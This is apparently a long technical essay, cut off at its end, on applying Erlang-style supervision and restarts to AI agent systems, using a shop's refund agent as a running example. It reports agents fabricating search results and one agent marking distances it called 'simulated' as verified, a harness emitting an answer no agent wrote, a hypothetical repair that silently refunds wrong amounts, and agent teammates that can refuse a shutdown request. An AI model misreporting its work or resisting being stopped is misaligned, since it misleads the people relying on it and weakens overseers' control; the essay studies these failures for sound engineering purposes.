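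Akka also ends children before their parents, but it does this by stopping them. Under structured concurrency, a parent that reaches the end of the block waits for its children to finish. The shop's orchestrator could write its closing summary while the kettle refund was still in progress, but it could not finish until the refund agent had. No subagent would be left running without an orchestrator, and an error could go unnoticed only if the programmer deliberately ignored it.

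In exchange, the programmer gives up independent lifetimes. A refund agent could not outlive its orchestrator to finish a slow payment, though a detached Ray actor could. An agent that hangs also keeps its parent waiting, so each block needs a time limit. The block does not restart anything either, so a parent that wants another attempt has to catch the error and start the work again. This makes the parent responsible for both work and recovery, which Armstrong wanted to separate.

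Cancelling the other children is a particular problem for the shop. If the email agent fails because of a bad address, the block also cancels the refund agent, perhaps while it is waiting for the payment service to reply. The refund agent can catch the cancellation and wait for the reply, but then the orchestrator has to wait too. If the refund agent stops immediately, the orchestrator receives the email agent's error and has no record of whether the customer was refunded.

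## Supervision in AI agent systems

Developers have built agent systems with supervisors modelled on Erlang's, and the companies behind widely used coding agents have made their own rules for what happens when an agent fails. Both groups have published many descriptions of their systems but very few measurements.

### Wactorz

In Wactorz, a user types a request, such as turning on the office light when the camera detects a person. A planning model writes a Python program for each step, and Wactorz starts each program as an agent, an actor with its own message queue. Nobody has to read the code before it runs. Kasnesis and colleagues expect these programs to contain bugs, so they put a supervisor above them.

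The supervisor uses `one_for_one`, so it restarts only the agent that crashed. A restarted OTP child starts with only its start arguments, but a Wactorz agent can save values in a database as it runs, and its replacement loads them. If the shop's refund agent saved the number of each order it had refunded, its replacement would have that list but would lose anything the old agent hadn't saved.

Restarting faulty code usually brings the same fault back, so after repeated errors Wactorz sends the code and the error report to a model, which rewrites the code. Wactorz saves the new version and uses it for later restarts.

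In a recorded demonstration, Kasnesis and colleagues asked for an agent that counts the people a camera sees and divides the count by zero once it reaches 10. When the count reached 10, the agent failed three times in four seconds. A model rewrote the code, and the agent resumed counting from 10, while another agent kept controlling a lamp. The whole demonstration, which also included moving the counter to a second computer, took less than four minutes and $0.13 worth of model calls.

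The rewritten agent no longer divided by zero, although the user had asked for the division. Kasnesis and colleagues acknowledge that a repair "restores liveness, not intent", and leave the user to check the new code. This repair was harmless, but suppose the shop's refund agent crashes on orders that have no price. A model told to stop the crashes might rewrite the agent to use the current catalogue price. The agent would then refund the wrong amounts without crashing, so a supervisor would not detect the problem.

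If an agent in Wactorz keeps crashing, the supervisor waits longer before each restart, first for minutes and eventually for up to an hour, but it never stops trying. Kasnesis and colleagues chose this because most outages end, and an agent that was no longer restarted would stay down until somebody noticed. If the agent's code doesn't compile, however, Wactorz reports the problem to the user and doesn't restart the agent.

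Each agent also sends a heartbeat every ten seconds, and a monitoring agent uses these to find and restart agents in trouble. Erlang's links and monitors only report that a process has ended or become unreachable, so they would miss an agent that is running but stuck.

Wactorz lacks one of Erlang's main protections, separate memory for each process. The agents on a machine normally share a single Python process and the same privileges, with no isolation from each other, so a faulty agent could damage another agent's data. Restarting only the crashed process makes sense in Erlang because the other processes' memory is separate. In Wactorz, the supervisor might restart the crashed agent but leave a damaged one running. Kasnesis and colleagues recommend running model-written code on a separate machine or in a restricted container.

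They conclude that supervision "makes LLM-written code safe enough to run unattended", which goes well beyond their evidence. They report one run of one scenario, with a fault they planted, and give no success rates for repairs.

### Zhu's expiring permissions

An OTP programmer chooses one restart strategy for each supervisor. Zhu's framework instead sets the scope of each restart according to the dependencies between the agents in a task. A worker restarts alone if its failure affects no other agent. If downstream agents rely on its output, they restart with it. The whole group restarts only if its members share inseparable state. This addresses Neykova and Yoshida's complaint that fixed strategies restart too much or too little. However, Zhu offers no proof comparable to theirs, which shows that no process waits forever after recovery by their method.

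The framework also sorts errors before anything restarts, into three kinds that an OTP supervisor does not distinguish. After a temporary error, such as a timeout, an agent may try the same task again. An error that would recur every time, such as a missing permission, stops the task, and the failure is reported one level up with the evidence and the cost so far. A fault that affects several groups stops the whole organization of agents.

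The most useful addition for the shop is the lease, Zhu's term for a temporary grant of permissions. A lease specifies one agent, one task, the data and tools the agent may use, a budget and an expiry time. Before a change takes effect, ordinary software outside the model checks that the request has the right form, the lease is still active and covers the change, and any preconditions hold.

Leases would make it less risky for the orchestrator to replace a refund agent that has lost its connection but is still running. The agent's lease ends when it misses a heartbeat, after which it can no longer start a payment. A rule set in advance determines whether a request it has already sent is completed or cancelled.

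Zhu acknowledges that this protection depends on every tool and password being behind the software that checks leases. If the refund agent has its own password for the payment service, it can continue to pay after its lease has ended.

The small tests of the prototype show that the system can be built, but not that it works better than a simpler one. Zhu plans to compare it with a single strong agent and other multi-agent designs, and to measure how quickly it recovers from deliberately introduced failures. Zhu also wants to measure the risk that expiring permissions will block legitimate work.

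### Jido and the case for Elixir

Jido is an agent framework for Elixir that uses OTP directly. Each agent runs in its own Erlang process under an ordinary supervisor. In Jido's introductory example, a support agent and a billing agent run under a `one_for_one` supervisor, so the billing agent keeps working if the support agent crashes. The core packages are still in beta.

The claim that Jido provides "self-healing agents with no custom recovery code" may be true of a support agent that answers questions, but a billing agent would need code to find out which bills it had already sent, because a restarted agent begins with fresh state.

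Jido separates deciding from acting. One function computes the agent's next state, and Jido then carries out the resulting instructions, called directives. According to Jido, if the process crashes between the two steps, the state is still consistent and work continues after the restart. But if the process decides to refund 40 euros and crashes before paying, a replacement with fresh state has no record of that decision. The customer gets no money unless somebody saved the directive or sends the refund order again.

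Elixir programmers have argued for some time that agent developers are rebuilding what Erlang already has. George Guimarães made this argument in a 2026 essay that calls agent orchestrators a bad clone of Elixir. In the Hacker News discussion *What years of production-grade concurrency teaches us about building AI agents* (ellieh, 2026), a programmer who had built fairly large OTP systems agreed with the essay's core claim that conversations with an agent, like the telephone calls Erlang was designed for, last a long time, hold state and often fail.

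The same programmer doubted that Erlang's scheduler, which shares processor time among processes, matters much for agents. If an agent spends 95% of its time waiting for a model provider, even a perfect scheduler could shorten its run by at most 5%.

The reply is convincing about speed, but supervision is useful because an agent can crash while it waits, and something has to detect the crash and respond. Erlang's scheduler also helps with isolation by interrupting any process that computes for too long. In Wactorz, a slow function could hold up every other agent in the same Python process, so Wactorz runs ordinary functions on separate threads. Wactorz shows that developers can have supervisors without Erlang, but they have to write more of the protections themselves.

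In the forum thread *Is anyone working on "AI Agents" in Elixir?*, Jido's developer was more cautious than its advertising and admitted that some of its features are limited versions of what OTP already provides. A program that only passes prompts to a model needs no agent framework, and an ordinary job queue works well. The developer also thought Elixir would suit large swarms of agents, which were then still an aspiration. Anthropic has since run such a swarm, with 1,000 agents working on one proof.

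OpenAI's Symphony gave Elixir programmers a prominent example to cite. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) introduce it in *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration*, which describes a team that had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write all the code for an internal tool. Symphony connects Codex to a project board where people list work as tickets. All Things How explains that Symphony starts one agent for each active ticket, in a separate workspace, and retries failures until the ticket reaches a state such as "Human Review" or "Done".

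The reference implementation of OpenAI's Symphony is in Elixir, and the forum post *OpenAI just chose Elixir to orchestrate AI agents* celebrated that it was not in Python, Go or Node. The choice is evidence that Elixir suits the job, but InfoQ (2026) points out that Symphony is mainly a written specification from which any organization can build its own orchestrator. Others can therefore follow the specification without using Elixir.

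### Subagents in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and its main agent can create subagents. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, if a provider error cuts off a subagent's answer partway through the text, Claude Code first prompts the subagent to continue. If the model is unavailable, Claude Code can switch to a fallback model that the user has chosen. If these measures fail, the main agent receives the error, usually with the subagent's last output.

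When a Claude Code subagent fails, the main agent or the user decides whether to try again. An OTP supervisor makes this decision by a fixed rule and counts its restarts. Claude Code runs at most 20 subagents at once by default, but it does not limit how many the main agent may create during a session. A main agent that kept replacing one failing subagent would never reach that limit, so the limit does not cap restarts as OTP's restart intensity does.

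The main agent can also resume an old subagent instead of creating a new one. A resumed subagent keeps its whole history, including its tool calls and their results. Similarly, a new harness in Anthropic's hosted service continues from the session log.

In Erlang, a replacement can take over its predecessor's name and receive messages sent to that name. Claude Code, by contrast, refuses to deliver a message if a newer agent has taken a name the main agent used earlier, and it reports which agent now has the name. This is a sensible precaution because an instruction such as "go ahead with the second option" would be meaningless to a replacement that had never seen the options, or worse, the replacement might misinterpret it.

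Users can also run whole sessions in the background. Each session is a separate operating-system process under a program that Anthropic calls the supervisor. When a session ends, the supervisor's response depends on how it ended.

| What happened | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The session's process exited unexpectedly | Restarts it |
| The user moved a session to the background and later ended its process, for example with `kill` | Marks it as stopped and does not restart it |
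| The session finished or was waiting for a message, and nobody had it open for about an hour | Ends the process, and resumes the conversation when the user next replies |
| The machine shut down while the session was working, and it had made progress in the last 48 hours | Shows it as failed until the user opens it or replies |
| The same, but its last progress was more than 48 hours ago | Shows it as stopped, and asks for a second key press before resuming from the list |
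| The supervisor itself ended, on macOS or Linux | Stops all sessions unless a new supervisor connects within about a minute |

In the second row, Claude Code respects the user's decision to end the process, which an OTP supervisor might undo.

When the supervisor restarts a session, the background subagents that the main agent had started carry over to the new process. With ordinary Erlang links, the crash would have ended them. Carrying them over saves work, since a subagent may have been reading code for half an hour. But Claude Code never restarts a background job that consists only of a shell command, because that would run the command a second time.

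When the user runs a session directly in a terminal, exiting it stops any running subagents, but Claude Code first warns the user and offers to move the session to the background. A subagent can create its own subagents, and in interactive use it waits for their results before it finishes. In some other configurations it doesn't wait, and a subagent that outlasts its parent reports to the main agent instead. Erlang has no such fallback for a process that keeps running after its parent finishes normally.

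Claude Code has a third arrangement, an experimental feature called agent teams, in which a lead agent directs other full sessions called teammates. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* lists several problems with teammates' lifetimes. Teammates normally run inside the lead's process. If the user later resumes the lead's session, these teammates are not restored, so the lead may send messages to teammates that no longer exist. Teammates can instead run in separate terminal panes, but the terminal session may then outlast the lead, and the user has to close it by hand.

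In Claude Code, the lead can ask a teammate to shut down, and the teammate can refuse and explain why. Refusing might let it finish a refund that is halfway through. But an OTP supervisor can always end its child with `kill`, and the shop's owner needs that power too. A person can stop a teammate directly from the lead's terminal.

### Codex and CoderClaw

In Codex, the main agent waits for all the subagents it requested to return their results before combining them into a summary. This resembles structured concurrency. OpenAI also offers developers a multi-agent service, whose harness gives the main agent tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt subagents. OpenAI's *Subagents* does not specify what happens to running subagents if the main agent crashes, so a developer who relies on a particular behavior would need to test it.

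Codex has a good rule for detecting unfinished work. In an experimental feature for large batches, Codex creates one subagent for each row of a table, with a default time limit of 30 minutes. Each subagent must report its result exactly once. If it ends without reporting, Codex marks the row with an error.

An Erlang supervisor could miss an agent's failure if, for example, the harness treated a truncated answer as complete. If a shop using agents to process refunds required an explicit report for each one, it would find any missing reports regardless of how the agents ended. A report could still be wrong.

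CoderClaw, another coding agent, stops all the subagents below an orchestrator when a user stops the orchestrator. A user can also stop a single subagent, which stops its children too.

Stopping every agent may not stop everything they started. Khan (2026) tested open-source agent frameworks and found that external actions could still complete after the run was cancelled.

### Whether anybody still wants the task done

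An OTP supervisor's child specification doesn't record who asked for the work or whether they still want it. This hardly matters in a telephone exchange, because the specification describes a service, such as connecting calls, that the operator wants running all the time. The lamp agent in Wactorz is also a service. Its user expects it to come back after a reboot, so Wactorz keeps a list of the agents to restore.

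A refund, by contrast, is a task meant to be done once, and circumstances may have changed before the restart. Suppose the shop's owner approves the kettle refund on Monday, but the refund agent's machine fails before the agent sends the request. On Tuesday the customer agrees to take a new kettle instead of the money, and an employee notes this in the order. The machine comes back on Wednesday, and the supervisor restarts the refund agent with Monday's arguments. The agent has a clear instruction and a working password, so it pays. The customer now has both a new kettle and 40 euros. A check for duplicate payments would not have caught the mistake, because the agent paid only once.

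The supervisor had everything it needed to start the agent, but the owner's approval was out of date. To detect this, the software has to check a record outside the agent before the agent acts, and people must be able to update that record when they change their minds.

Symphony already keeps such a record on its project board. Symphony starts agents only for active tickets, so a closed ticket should not get a new agent. The shop could use the order's status in the same way. This depends on people keeping the board up to date. If the employee had agreed to the exchange by phone and written nothing down, the ticket would still be active on Wednesday.

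Claude Code relies partly on elapsed time to judge whether a user's instructions still hold. It restarts a crashed session immediately, when the user has had little chance to reconsider. After a shutdown, it doesn't restart the session until the user returns to it. This is a reasonable approximation for coding, but in other settings a customer can change their mind within a minute, and an approval from three days ago may still be valid.

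Claude Code also tracks who stopped a subagent. If the main agent stopped it, the main agent can resume it by sending a message. If the user stopped it, Claude Code refuses the message and tells the main agent that the subagent was cancelled. Without this rule, a main agent still trying to complete its task could undo the user's decision.

Permissions can also become outdated. When the supervisor restarts a background session in Claude Code, the session keeps the permission mode the user chose earlier, which determines what it may do without asking. This is convenient after a brief crash. But a user who let an agent act freely while watching it on Monday afternoon may not want it to have the same freedom on Wednesday night. Codex gives each new subagent the main agent's current permissions, including changes the user made during the session, so if the owner had withdrawn permission to make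 payments, a replacement refund agent would not get it back.

A restarted agent may also need an approval that its predecessor was still waiting for. In Wactorz, an agent's question to a person survives a restart, and the agent keeps waiting for the answer. When Codex runs without a person present, an action that needs new approval fails, and the main agent receives the error. Claude Code does not accept a message from another agent as the user's approval, so a restarted orchestrator can't authorize a payment by telling the refund agent that the owner agreed to it.

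The shop should check the approval again just before each payment, not only when the supervisor restarts the agent. Otherwise, an agent that reads documents for ten minutes before paying could act on an approval that the owner has since withdrawn. A gap would remain between the check and the payment, but of seconds rather than days.

When no person is available, Zhu allows agents to continue only with reversible work that a person has approved in advance. Riskier decisions wait or stop. Under this rule, a refund agent that crashed at night would leave the kettle refund until the owner returned in the morning.

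## Which faults a restart cures

Even if the shop's owner still wants the kettle refunded, a restart helps only if the new agent doesn't fail in the same way. Another attempt will probably work if the connection to the payment service dropped for a second, but if the agent crashes on every order that has no price, its replacement will too. Supervised restart's suitability for AI agents therefore depends partly on which kind of fault they have more often.

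### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong defines an error as a situation in which the programmer doesn't know what to do. If a program tries to open a missing file, and the programmer expected this and wrote code for it, he doesn't count it as an error. His example of an error involves a function that translates commands for a microprocessor. The specification says that "load" becomes 1 and "store" becomes 2, but it doesn't mention "jump", so the programmer can't write sensible code for a request to translate "jump".

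The process should therefore stop. Armstrong calls it pointless to keep running code in a process after such an error. Any further output would be a guess, and other processes might rely on it. The process may also have damaged its own data before the error was detected, which is the reason Pekko's documentation gives for discarding a failed actor's state. The process's supervisor, whose memory is undamaged, can then start a replacement.

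If the replacement fails too, Armstrong wants the system to try a simpler task, then an even simpler one. As the tasks get simpler, protecting the system from damage becomes more important than offering full service. An OTP supervisor doesn't switch to simpler tasks by itself. In the shop, a simpler task than paying a refund would be to put the order on a list for the owner.

The argument depends on three conditions:

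- Something notices the fault.
- The fault is temporary, or it lies in the state that the restart discards.
- The state from which the replacement starts is sound.

### Faults that vanish on a second try

Gray's *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985) analyzes failures in computers that Tandem designed to keep running when a part failed. In a conjecture that Armstrong cites, Gray proposes that most faults in finished software are "soft", meaning that the operation usually works if the program returns to its initial state and tries again.

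Gray calls these faults Heisenbugs, after the physicist Werner Heisenberg, because they tend to disappear when a programmer looks for them. A Bohrbug comes back every time, which makes it easy to reproduce, so programmers find most Bohrbugs during testing and the first months of use. The bugs that remain need rare conditions, such as a full memory or two processes acting in an unlucky order, and those conditions have changed a moment later.

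To test this, Gray examined the print spooler's error logs on several dozen Tandem systems. When a spooler process detected a fault, it stopped, and a second process running the same code tried the operation again. Only one of the 132 software faults in the logs made the second process fail too.

Lee and Iyer (1995), in *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System*, looked more closely at why the second try works. They studied operating system faults serious enough to halt a processor, using reports from customers' machines over four months in 1991. Important programs on these machines ran as a pair of processes. The primary did the work and regularly sent its state to a backup on another processor, which took over if the primary failed. Of the 169 software failures they could classify, 138 (82%) halted only one processor, and the system kept running.

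But only 40 of those 138 failures were cases in which the backup repeated the same task without triggering the fault again. In one case, a busy processor had run out of memory buffers, and a bug made the program behave as if it had received one. The backup's processor was probably less busy and had a buffer available.

In another 28 failures, the backup never repeated the task. Some of these tasks were commands typed by an operator, which the system did not resubmit. In 22 more, the process that failed was itself a backup, so no work stopped, but the failure would not have happened without the pairs. Leaving out both groups lowers the success rate from 82% to 74%. Most of the other failures had causes that nobody had identified or that Lee and Iyer could not classify.

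In another 17 failures, the same fault halted the backup as well. Together with the 40 successful repeats, that suggests a second try worked about 70% of the time, which is good but well short of Gray's 131 out of 132.

If an order makes the refund agent crash, the shop can leave that order alone, like the 28 tasks that never ran again, and continue with the others. The customer with the kettle still has no refund, but the other customers don't have to wait.

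### Faults that come back

Bug reports are less encouraging. In 2000, researchers published a classification of 139 serious bugs that users had reported in the web server Apache, the desktop software GNOME and the database MySQL. Of these, 113 occurred every time the program received the same requests. For example, Apache crashed when it received a very long web address, and MySQL crashed when a user requested a count on an empty table. Another 14 depended on a condition that would probably last, such as a full disk. Only 12, or 9%, depended on a condition that was likely to change by the next attempt, such as the timing of two events.

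These numbers contradict Gray's less than they seem to. Gray counted failures, whereas the later researchers counted each bug once, however often it caused a failure. Users may also fail to report a bug they can't reproduce, and ordinary software gets less testing than Tandem's did.

The researchers also assumed a recovery system that restores everything the program had in memory, because a general-purpose tool can't identify which parts are safe to lose. An Erlang restart discards that memory. The researchers counted an Apache memory leak among the 113 bugs that recur. The leak could fill more than 100 megabytes in under five hours and eventually made the server freeze or crash. A clean restart would have emptied the memory and kept the server running for a few more hours. The share of bugs that an Erlang-style restart can cure, at least for a while, is therefore higher than 9%, though the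 study doesn't give a figure.

*The Impact of Recovery Mechanisms on the Likelihood of Saving Corrupted State* (Chandra and Chen, 2002) examines another danger of restoring the old state. A recovery system that saves a program's state at regular intervals may save it after a fault has corrupted it. Saving more often reduces the work lost in a crash, but makes it more likely that the latest copy is corrupted.

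### Restarting one component at a time

In *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tested small restarts on an auction website they had built from components that kept no important data of their own. A database held bids and user accounts, and a separate store held the details of each user's visit. The researchers introduced 26 kinds of fault, including deadlocks, memory leaks and corrupted data.

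For 19 of the 26 kinds of fault, the site recovered without restarting anything larger than its components. Restarting one component took about half a second, compared with 19 seconds for the whole server process. In a test with three faults, 233 user requests failed when only components restarted, 98% fewer than the 11,752 that failed when the whole process restarted. Candea and Fox, in *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems*, report a smaller gain for a similar site, with 65% fewer failed requests.

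Candea and colleagues could not find a systematic study of real faults in such systems, so they chose the faults on advice from people in the industry. The result of 19 out of 26 therefore does not mean that restarts cure 73% of failures in practice.

Their most useful result for agents concerns corrupted data. They inserted empty values, impossible values, and values that looked valid but were wrong, such as another user's ID. Empty and impossible values usually caused an error, and a restart cleared them. With plausible wrong values, the site often came back with false entries still in its database, which somebody had to correct by hand.

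Plausible wrong values were also hard to detect. A simple monitor checked for error messages and other obvious signs of failure, but it could not detect a changed bid amount. To detect such changes, the researchers ran a second copy of the site without faults and compared the two copies' responses to every request. The shop can't check its refund agent this way because it has no second agent that it knows to be right.

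The auction site was also easier to restart than many agents are. Its requests were short, so a restart lost little work, and many of them could run again, whereas a restarted agent may lose hours of reading.

### What kept the AXD301 running

Erlang programmers often cite the AXD301, Ericsson's telephone switch, as proof that "let it crash" works. The best-known figure, which Armstrong also repeated, is 99.9999999% availability, or about 32 milliseconds of downtime a year. Mats Cronqvist, who worked on the switch, later said that the figure came from British Telecom and referred to a trial period.

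No ordinary trial could establish such a figure, because at that rate the downtime would take about 32 years to add up to one second. A trial without an outage shows only that the switch didn't fail during that time. The switch also had duplicate hardware, so even an accurate figure would not show how much the supervisors contributed.

Armstrong's thesis gives better evidence, from Ericsson's trouble reports. In May 2003, a process that collected performance measurements crashed because a function received a combination of values that its code did not cover. The crash reports stopped when somebody turned the measurements off, and calls were not affected. In April 2002, another process failed while one processor was taking over work from another, and calls also continued. In both cases Ericsson corrected the fault in a later release and saw no pressing need to repair the current one.

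The measurement fault was a Bohrbug, so restarting the process could not cure it. The calls survived because the faulty process was separate from the processes that handled them. Isolation provides some of the benefit that people credit to restarts in Erlang. It would protect the shop's other orders even if the refund agent never recovered.

According to Armstrong, Ulf Wiger, the switch's chief software architect, found that restarting a failed process with the same arguments often worked. When it didn't, restarting the level above generally did not help either, so the engineers kept their supervision trees flat. This is evidence against passing a failure up through many levels, each restarting more of the program. The order reader's damaged price disappeared only after a restart higher up, but such cases seem to have been unusual in the AXD301.

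The engineers also decided in advance what a crash was allowed to destroy. Six processes set up each call. Once the call was connected, the switch reduced the information it needed to a record of about one kilobyte, copied the record to a second machine and ended the six processes. If the machine crashed during set-up, the call was lost and the caller tried again, but if it crashed later, the second machine continued the call from the record.

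An agent's context may hold the owner's approval, a receipt from the payment service, a misread web page and a plan based on that page, all unsorted in one long text. A restart can remove the misreading by discarding that text, but this also loses the receipt.

### Noticing that an agent has gone wrong

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of which were trying to answer research questions. For each run, they looked for the earliest error that led to the final failure and considered what could have stopped it.

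The errors came early, typically 18% of the way through a run, and few were the kind that crashes a program. In 42% of the runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run. Armstrong's function crashes if it is given "jump" to translate, but a language model in the same position would probably offer a translation.

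About three quarters of the failed runs ended with a wrong answer, and the rest with no answer. A supervisor that reacts only to abnormal exits would have treated most of the wrong answers as finished work.

In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the contradiction, and usually none mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. One agent, whose job was to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances to them were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

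Gray and Armstrong give opposite advice on how to make a program stop when something is wrong. Gray wants each process to check all its inputs, intermediate results and outputs. Armstrong tells programmers not to write such defensive code. His advice works in Erlang because the language raises an exception when no part of the code matches the data. Nothing automatically raises an exception when a model's text is wrong, so an agent needs Gray's checks.

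Wang and colleagues judged from reading the logs that an independent judge that read the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. A precise description of the task and its limits, fixed at the start, could have caught it in 67%, and checking beliefs against the outside world before acting on them could have caught it in 43%. Nobody has rerun the agents with these checks in place.

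For the shop, a check against the outside world might compare the refund with the customer's payment. If the two don't match, ordinary code can end the agent with an error before it issues the refund, and the supervisor can then respond to the crash.

Some of the systems in the study did crash, but the harness hid the crashes. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs several specialist agents. In 26 of these runs, the orchestrator crashed after the model provider's content filter rejected one of its requests. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The original dataset's annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs.

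"Let it crash" would have been good advice for this harness. If it had stopped with an error, a supervisor could have responded and nobody would have mistaken the answer for the agents' work. Restarting from the same conversation might have triggered the filter again, because the text that set it off would still have been there, but a new conversation might have avoided it.

### Errors in the plan or the instructions

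Wang and colleagues also asked whether returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough. They judged that it would have been in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. In the remaining four, the error had spread to shared state, which restoring one agent would not fix.

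Even in the 35 runs, something other than the saved states would have had to notice the error and work out how far back to go. Wang and colleagues list saving and restoring among the measures that would have both detected and reached the error in only one run.

In 13 runs, the fault was present before the agents started work. In most of them, a manager agent gave its team a garbled description of the task or a different task. Suppose the customer used a voucher and paid only 32 euros for the 40-euro kettle. The orchestrator overlooks the voucher and tells the refund agent to pay 40 euros. If the refund agent crashes before paying, its supervisor starts another with the same instruction, and the new agent pays 8 euros too much.

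Wiger found that restarting a process with the same arguments often worked, but in the AXD301 switch those arguments came from tested code. When a model writes the arguments, they may contain the fault. Restarting the orchestrator as well gives it another chance to see the voucher. Restarts higher up the tree may therefore be more useful for agents than they were for the switch, though they also interrupt more work.

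The figure of 35 out of 95 is not comparable with Lee and Iyer's 82%, because the Tandem reports include failures that the system survived, while Wang and colleagues studied only runs that failed in the end. Their sample excludes any run in which the harness lost its connection, tried again and finished the task. Restarts therefore probably cure a larger share of all agent faults than their figure suggests, and the share may be much larger in systems that depend on unreliable services.

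Another reason for caution is that Anthropic's model Claude did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have not yet had people check a sample of it. In runs where the original dataset had a human label for the decisive mistake, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that label 59% of the time. The two need not match, because Claude was labelling the earliest error rather than the decisive one. The runs also come from datasets released in 2025, and newer models may fail differently.

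### Starting afresh or carrying on

Returning an agent to the moment before an error keeps everything it had read and decided until then. A clean restart removes the whole conversation, including any plan the agent wrote for itself, so it might also help in some of the 56 runs.

One reason is that everything in a model's context can influence what it writes next. If an agent wrongly concludes at step 3 that an order has no voucher, that statement is still in its context at step 30. Telling the agent to try again does not remove the statement, but a fresh agent at least starts without it. In 34 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents or the harness responded to a problem, usually with a new plan or another attempt. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief, and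 the agents soon got stuck in the same way.

The other reason is that a model usually picks each piece of text partly at random from the likely continuations, which is called sampling. Two agents with identical instructions may therefore write different plans. An ordinary program that fails on an input will fail on it again unless something around it changes, but an agent may succeed the second time with nothing changed, so a bad plan can behave like a Heisenbug.

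Each further restart is less likely to work. Suppose the shop has 100 difficult refunds. In 50 of them the agent's instructions are sound, and each attempt has a 60% chance of success. In the other 50 the instructions are wrong, and no attempt can succeed. The first attempt completes 30 refunds. Restarting the 70 failures completes another 12, or 17%. Restarting the remaining 58 completes about 5, or 8%. Each failure makes it more likely that the fault is in the instructions, so the shop should set a low limit on restarts and then have somebody check the instructions.

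The example also assumes that the shop can recognize a successful refund. If it can't, sampling may just replace one wrong answer with another.

A clean restart loses the old agent's context and unread messages. The shop also has to pay for the new agent to reread what the old one had read, and the new agent may go down a dead end that the old one had already explored.

The harness could give the new agent a short summary of the failed attempt, but if the old agent writes the summary, it may repeat its false belief. One remedy is to pass on only statements that have a source, such as an order record or a reply from the payment service. Wang and colleagues judged tracking where facts came from to be the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more runs than for any other measure. Requiring a source would mainly filter out things the agent had made up, since a misread page is still a source.

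The table compares resuming from a saved log with a clean restart of the same agent, for faults that occur before the agent has changed anything outside itself.

| Fault | Resume from the log | Clean restart |
|---|---|---|
| The harness crashed because of unlucky timing | Usually works and keeps the work done so far | Usually works, but repeats the work |
| The model provider was briefly unavailable | Works once the service is back | Works once the service is back, but repeats the work |
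| The agent misread a page and built its plan on it | Keeps the misreading | May read the page correctly |
| The orchestrator gave the agent the wrong task | Keeps the wrong task | Gets the wrong task again, unless the orchestrator restarts too |
| A bug in the harness makes it crash on this order | Crashes again | Crashes again |
| The shop's own records are wrong | Keeps the false information | Reads the false information again |

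An exit reason can identify some of these faults. A provider timeout or a harness crash is little reason to doubt the agent's conversation, so the harness can resume from the log. If the agent keeps repeating itself or fails a check on its result, the conversation is suspect and a clean restart makes more sense. If the fresh agent fails the same check, operators should examine the instructions and the records before trying a third.

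## What a restart repeats in the outside world

If an agent has already changed something outside itself, restarting it can repeat the change. Whether a restart repeats the kettle refund depends on when the agent crashes.

### One refund and four places to crash

A refund agent reads the order, sends the payment service a request to refund 40 euros, waits for the reply, and then marks the order as refunded in the shop's records. Suppose a supervisor replaces the agent after every crash and gives the new agent the same order. The new agent first checks whether the order is still awaiting a refund, which is the shop's only protection against paying twice.

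| When the agent crashes | What the shop's records show | What the new agent does | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it sends the request | Awaiting refund | Sends the first request | 40 euros |
| While the request is on its way | Awaiting refund | Sends a second request | 80 euros, or 40 if the first request got lost |
| After the payment service has paid, but before the agent records it | Awaiting refund | Sends a second request | 80 euros |
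| After the agent records the payment | Refunded | Stops | 40 euros |

In the first three rows, the new agent finds the same record, so it does the same thing. That is right if the old agent never sent its request, but the new agent cannot tell from the record whether the request was sent. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for AI agents, never treats a missing reply, a timeout or a dead process as evidence that an action did not happen.

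The new agent could also ask the payment service whether it has already refunded the kettle. This usually works if the payment is complete, but it can mislead while the first request is still in progress. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) point out in *RetryBench* that "not found" can mean the first request failed for good, is still running, or has finished but doesn't yet appear in the service's listing. Sending the request again completes the refund if the first one failed, but otherwise pays the customer twice.

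Even a crash after the refund is recorded can leave work unfinished. If the old agent had not yet sent its confirmation to the email agent, the new agent finds a completed refund and stops, so the customer has the money but never gets the email. If the new agent followed its start arguments without checking for an earlier refund, it would pay again here too.

AI agents also tend to take longer than ordinary programs to record a payment after making it. An ordinary program can record the payment milliseconds after the reply arrives. An agent's model first has to write a second tool call to update the order, which may take 20 seconds. The agent therefore depends on one more model call at the point where a failure does the most harm.

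Recording the refund before paying it would not solve the problem. If the agent crashed between the two steps, its replacement would find the order marked as refunded, and the customer would get nothing.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes three mistakes that software can make when it doesn't know whether an action took place. It can repeat the action and pay twice. It can assume the action succeeded and leave the customer unpaid. Or it can try to reverse the action, for example by charging the customer 40 euros to cancel a refund that never happened. Databases that share a transaction can resolve such doubts with a recovery protocol. An outside payment service doesn't run one with the shop, so the doubt remains unless the service offers a way to resolve it, such as a payment status lookup.

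*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) measured how often simple agent software repeats an action. Language models had proposed the actions beforehand, so every version of the software handled the same requests. In 200 tests, the software either crashed just after an action took effect or received the same request again. Three versions kept no durable record of each action, and each repeated the action in 117 of the 200 tests.

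Whether the action could take effect twice made a large difference. In a further 100 tests in which the reply was lost or late, each simple version repeated all 32 alerts and all 34 ticket updates, but none of the 34 changes to case status. The case system accepted a change only if the case was still in the expected state, so it rejected the second request. A payment service would protect the shop in the same way if it refunded each order only once instead of sending 40 euros for every request.

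### The output commit problem

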